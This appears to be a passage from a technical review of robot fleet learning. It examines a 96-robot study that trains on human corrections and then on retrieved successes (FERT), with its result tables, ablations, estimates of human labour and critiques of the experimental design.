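The SOP and LWD experiments show that a few hours of fleet work can improve one policy on many tasks at once, whether the policy learns by imitating corrections or by reinforcement learning. On groceries, imitating corrections is hard to beat, with success rates of 94% in one study and 96% in the other. On long tasks, reinforcement learning has produced the best result so far. The experiments don't show that reinforcement learning improves a policy more than imitation does when both use the same corrections,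 because nobody has trained the same starting policy with each method on one fleet's recordings.

### The human share

Wang and colleagues do not report how many supervisors LWD's robots had or how often they took over, so we can't calculate how much LWD gains from a given amount of human effort. For RECAP, we know that attempts with corrections made up 51% of the new data for espresso, 39% for varied laundry and 38% for boxes. These percentages include any attempt in which a person stepped in and don't show how long that person was in control.

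LWD's stored data also took human work. If each hour of play took one operator an hour, the 188 hours amount to nearly five 40-hour weeks of deliberately exploring failures, about three times the total robot time in the four-hour session. A company with months of failed attempts on file might need less play data, but the team did not test LWD without it.

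## A 96-robot fleet that stops collecting corrections

SOP and LWD both kept people ready to take over for as long as their fleets were learning. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026 by Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI, used corrections only at the start. After that, up to 96 robots learned from their own successful attempts with nobody steering them. The team call this Collective Experience Learning (CEL).

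They argue that staffing is the constraint, because a company can keep buying robots, but each correction takes a skilled operator who is watching that robot at the right moment, and it is hard to add operators as fast as robots. People had already taught these robots twice, first with demonstrations and then with corrections, so the experiments show something narrower than the headline of a Chinese news report, 紫牛新闻's *机器人不用人教了，96台“教学相长”把活干成？* (2026), which suggests that robots no longer need human teachers.

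The robots, AgiBot's two-armed G2 model, worked on five tabletop tasks: arranging flowers in a vase, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone charger, screwing together a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Each task had its own policy, which started from the VLA π0. The team tested each policy in 120 attempts, 60 on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. The scoring was strict. On three of the tasks, for example, a robot failed if it made no progress for more than eight seconds.

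### Corrections from up to sixteen robots

After training on demonstrations, the team ran human-gated DAgger on several robots at once, a method they call multi-robot HG-DAgger. The software stored only attempts that ended in success, and the only corrections it trained on were one-second chunks in which a person had supplied every action. It also skipped the start of each takeover, when operators may hesitate or move abruptly. This cut is fixed, whereas ROVE handles the same problem by learning to rate such moments.

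A last filter ignored the examples in each training batch that the policy fitted worst, because about 5–10% of examples had unusually high losses. This can throw away good corrections, since a high loss may mean that the operator slipped, that the policy hasn't learned a recovery yet, or that one operator does it differently from the rest. The team acknowledge that an action with a high loss isn't necessarily wrong, but they did not test a policy trained without the filter.

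The table shows success rates by the number of robots that supplied corrections. For three tasks, the team also trained a policy on the pooled data from all the runs.

| Task | Demonstrations only | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 35.8% | 85.8% | 90.8% | 98.3% | not run | not run |
| T-shirt | 65.0% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 85.8% | not run | not run |
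| Phone charging | 15.8% | 0.8% | 59.2% | 59.2% | not run | 60.0% |
| Stool | 63.3% | 1.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 81.7% |
| Phone packaging | 1.7% | 1.7% | 32.5% | 65.0% | 67.5% | 79.2% |

Corrections raised mean success from 36.3% to 81.0%, based on the last policy in each row. This is a large gain on real hardware, so the study is good evidence for corrections as well as a challenge to them.

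Correcting a single robot sometimes made the policy much worse. On the stool, its successes fell from 76 in 120 attempts to two. The team suggest that the policy overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. This is plausible, since correcting four robots was enough to reverse the drop, but nobody tested the two causes separately by having several operators correct one robot or one operator correct several.

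### Why more robots stopped helping

As fleets grew, adding robots helped less and less. Phone charging did no better with eight robots than with four. Phone packaging had three more successes out of 120 with sixteen robots than with eight, a difference that could easily be chance. On the stool task, sixteen robots produced a clearly worse policy than eight.

The team suggest that people may have been unable to watch and correct so many robots at once. If so, each robot in a larger fleet should have received fewer takeovers, or later ones. The study does not report takeovers by fleet size. It also does not give the number of operators, even in its appendices, so sixteen robots may have had sixteen supervisors or four. The team also mention that the data may have changed as the fleet grew. More robots probably meant more operators, and so more disagreement between corrections, but this is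 also a guess.

The pooled results suggest that on at least one task, packaging, more corrections, or more varied ones, could still improve the policy after the curve for single runs had almost flattened. The four packaging runs used 1, 4, 8 and 16 robots, so their pooled data amount to the output of a 29-robot fleet. Training on that pool raised success from 67.5% to 79.2%. Pooling made no difference on phone charging, and on the stool task it only brought the policy back to its performance with eight robots.

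Each figure comes from one training run, so the decline on the stool may just reflect a bad run. The team never corrected more than sixteen robots at once, so we can infer little from the levelling-off about what corrections from 96 robots would have done.

### Finding the successes that match a failure

In the second stage, the robots acted alone and the policy trained on what they did. Simply imitating every success would spend most of the training on steps the robots had already mastered. The team's algorithm, failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning (FERT), uses the failures to decide which parts of the successes to practise:

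1. After each attempt, a person labels it a success or a failure.
2. Successful attempts go into a shared store, which drops the oldest data as new data arrive. The policy learns only from actions in this store.
3. From each failed attempt, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions, ending a third of a second before the recording does.
4. It searches every stored success for the stretch that most resembles those three seconds.
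5. It keeps the ten closest stretches and extends each by one second in both directions.
6. It makes training draw examples from those stretches more often. The robots receive new weights every 500 training steps.

The search in step 4 must allow for robots that move at different speeds. It pairs each frame of the failure, in order, with one frame of the success, and each match must lie one or two frames after the previous match. The matching stretch of the success can therefore be up to about twice as long as the failure.

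Suppose, for simplicity, that each frame is a single number, the height of the robot's hand above the box in centimetres. Just before a lid toppled, the heights were 6, 4 and 2. One stored success went through 8, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 0. If we skip the 5, its 6, 4 and 2 match exactly, so the average distance is zero. Another success went through 9, 8, 7, 5, 3 and 1. One of its best matches is 7, 5 and 3, with an average distance of 1, so the first success ranks higher. In the real system, each frame is a long list of numbers that come partly from the VLA's own vision network.

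Every one-second chunk in the store starts with a weight of 0.5. After each failure, the software multiplies all weights by 0.88, then adds to each weight the share of its chunk that lies inside a retrieved stretch.

| Position of the chunk | At first | After one failure | After four failures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a retrieved stretch | 0.5 | 1.44 | 3.64 |
| Half inside | 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.97 |
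| Outside | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Training samples chunks in proportion to their weights. After four toppled lids, it samples a chunk of successful lid placement about twelve times as often as a chunk from a step that never fails. The method uses no value function, unlike RECAP and LWD, and the policy never imitates an action from a failed attempt.

The team also give a theoretical argument for this. Imitating the current policy's successes moves it in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, because failures contribute nothing to the update. If a task consists of independent steps, the benefit of practising a step is proportional to the square of its failure rate, so an example from a step that fails 20% of the time is worth 16 times as much as one from a step that fails 5% of the time.

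The proof covers one very small update. It assumes that the successes come from the current policy and that the search favours the steps that fail most. In practice, the store also contains successes from older versions of the policy. According to the theory, imitating successes should help a little even without the search, but in the experiment described below, imitating them without the search made the policy worse.

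### Results of the second stage

Mean success rose from 81.0% to 97.3% with the largest fleet tested on each task. The table also shows results for the smallest fleets and for six people who performed the same tasks by remote control.

| Task | Starting policy | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet | Six people: average | Six people: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) | 90.8% | 60–100% |
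| T-shirt | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) | 82.5% | 70–100% |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) | 71.7% | 60–95% |
| Stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) | 83.3% | 70–100% |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) | 75.0% | 25–95% |

On the flower task, the improvement is one more success in 120 attempts. The gains on the other tasks are much too large to be due to chance in the tests. For phone packaging, the success rate was 86.7% with 16 robots, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. The last two increases are only three or four more successes each, but there is a clear upward trend from 16 to 96 robots.

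On every task, though, the smallest fleet ended up performing worse than the policy it started from. The drops on flowers and T-shirts are small enough to be due to chance, but on phone charging, the success rate with two robots fell by a third. The team attributes the drops to a small fleet collecting too few successes to match the variety of its failures. The search always returns the ten closest stretches in the store, even when they match poorly, so a small store can direct training to the wrong actions.

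Every robot in these comparisons worked for the same length of time, so 96 robots supplied about six times as much experience as 16. The team did not test 16 robots for six times as long, so it is unclear whether a company needs a large fleet or could get the same result by running a small one for longer. With SOP, using four robots instead of one shortened the training but took more total robot time, and something similar may be true here.

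To see which parts of the method matter, the team changed one setting at a time on phone packaging with 16 robots.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.2% |
| Full method | 86.7% |
| No search, all successes weighted equally | 64.2% |
| No extension of the retrieved stretches | 57.5% |
| Weights multiplied by 0.8 instead of 0.88 | 70.8% |
| Weights multiplied by 0.95 instead of 0.88 | 82.5% |
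| New weights to the robots every 100 training steps | 75.0% |
| New weights to the robots every 1,500 training steps | 80.0% |

Without the search, the fleet's experience did more harm than good. Searching without extending the stretches was no better than not searching. This makes sense because a failure and its closest success look alike until something goes wrong, and the actions worth copying often come just after that.

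Four of the six altered versions ended below the starting policy, which suggests that using the method with a fleet of this size is risky. The setting for the weights has no obvious right value, and changing it from 0.88 to 0.8 turned a gain into a loss. These are again single runs, so some of the variation may be chance. Sending out new weights more often also didn't help here, although SOP sent them out every 25 steps.

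### Six people on the same tasks

The six operators each attempted each task 20 times, under the same rules as the robots. They succeeded 80.7% of the time on average, compared with 81.0% for the policies trained on corrections. These similar rates alone don't prove that imitating people limits a policy to human performance, or that a fleet has to learn from its own experience to do better.

The results on individual tasks don't fit that explanation very well, since the corrected policy was better than the human operators at arranging flowers and worse at charging the phone. There is also no strict reason for such a ceiling. Corrections come from the parts of an attempt where a person stepped in, and the software kept only successful attempts, so the training data were better than the operators' average work.

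The operators' scores also varied widely around the average. On phone packaging, two operators succeeded 19 times out of 20 and another only 5 times, though that same operator had a perfect score on flowers. On phone charging, four operators succeeded 12 or 13 times, and the other two 18 and 19 times. If the best operator for each task had done it, the average would have been 98%, about the same as the fleet's 97.3%. The 98% somewhat overstates the operators' skill, because the best of six scores, each from only 20 attempts, is partly due to luck.

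The second stage produced policies that beat a typical operator and roughly matched the best one. The results also suggest an experiment that the team did not run, in which only people who are good at a task supply corrections for it. MAMBA and MAPS were designed for this situation. It is unclear from the study whether the six people in the test had also supplied the corrections.

### The work that remains

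Even when a fleet needs no corrections, people still have other work to do. On the day of the 96-robot run, the robots made 9,834 attempts in just under seven working hours, or about 24 a minute. After each attempt, somebody had to judge whether it had succeeded and put everything back in its place. People also monitored the robots for safety and repaired them.

A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but only 1.3% of robot time was lost, because the software restarted the affected robots while the others kept working. Only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any given moment, though, and most of the others were presumably waiting for someone to reset the scene. The team calculated from the recorded timings that the fleet would have made only a third as many attempts if every update had waited for one attempt from each robot.

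The study does not report how many people did this work or how long it took. If labelling and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, the run needed about 82 hours of human work, enough to occupy twelve people without a break.

Collecting the corrections may have taken no more human time than the 82 hours of the second stage. The packaging data from the first stage contain 978 successful attempts, with a person in control for 58.4% of the frames. If each attempt took 3.2 minutes, the median in the 96-robot run, the robots ran for about 52 hours and people steered them for about 30. Even if every robot had its own supervisor throughout, and each reset also took 30 seconds, people would have spent about 60 hours in total. The true figure is higher because the software did not store failed attempts, but it could still be close to 82 hours.

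The second stage clearly requires less skill from people. Judging whether a box is properly closed and laying out the next set of parts takes far less training than steering two robot arms. For a company that can't find enough good operators, this may matter more than the number of hours. The work may also be easier to automate. A camera could check some of the outcomes, and some tasks can be arranged so that the robot fetches the next item itself, as SOP's laundry robots sometimes did. Labelling mistakes would then become the weak point, since a failure marked as a success is added directly to the actions the robots imitate.

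### Stopping corrections or doing without them

Corrections had already raised the policies' success rates to between 60% and 98% when the second stage began. The team did not try FERT on policies trained only on demonstrations. For phone packaging, that policy succeeded twice in 120 attempts. At that rate, 9,834 attempts would initially yield about 160 successes, and the search would have to find help for every failure among those successes. This might work with enough robots, but the experiments give no reason to expect it. They show that a fleet can stop collecting corrections once its policies succeed often enough, which on phone charging was as early as a 60% success rate.

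The results also don't show that stopping corrections was better than continuing them, because no run continued human-gated DAgger from the policies that began the second stage. The fleet-size curves show gains from corrections levelling off while the fleet's own experience still improves the policy, but the runs in the two stages differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. In the packaging runs, the corrected fleets started from a policy that almost always failed, had at most 16 robots, and stored about 34 successful attempts per robot. The 96-robot fleet started at 79% success and made about 102 attempts per robot. Human-gated DAgger also did not use anything the robots did on their own, and it had no search to direct its training to the difficult steps.

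Two other methods used new corrections from the same starting point. RECAP averaged 85.8%, but from a single round with far fewer attempts. RLT, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a small network to adjust the VLA's actions, used only one robot. On phone charging, it raised success from 60.0% to 75.8% in about 70 attempts, with a person in control for roughly 40% of the time. On phone packaging, it reached 85.0% after about 40 attempts, close to the 86.7% that FERT reached with 16 robots, though the gain over the starting policy is small enough to be chance. It changed little on the other three tasks. Corrections still look like the better choice with one or two robots, since FERT with two robots made phone charging worse.

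Corrections may also become necessary again when conditions change. According to AGIBOT, success and throughput fell when it moved its SOP fleets into unfamiliar surroundings, and recovered after a few hours of online training. That training could draw on human corrections. A fleet without them would have to recover by learning from whatever successes it still had. The team tested its policies on new robots of the same model, but not in new kinds of places. It leaves longer deployments and a wider range of tasks and robots to future work.

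A fair test would start several fleets of equal size from the same policy and give each the same number of human hours. One fleet would spend them on corrections, and another on labels and resets only. The hours would have to include watching and waiting, and researchers should record skilled and unskilled work separately because a company pays different rates for them. The fleets would need the same search for difficult steps, or researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from the data or from how training used it. Each fleet would also have to train more than once, given how much the single runs varied.

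A third fleet should combine the two. If a lid starts to tip and no robot has saved a tipping lid before, the search can find only attempts in which the lid never tipped. The policy may learn from these to place the lid more carefully, but not to rescue one that is tipping. If a supervisor catches the lid once, that rescue goes into the store, and the search can find it after any later failure of that kind.
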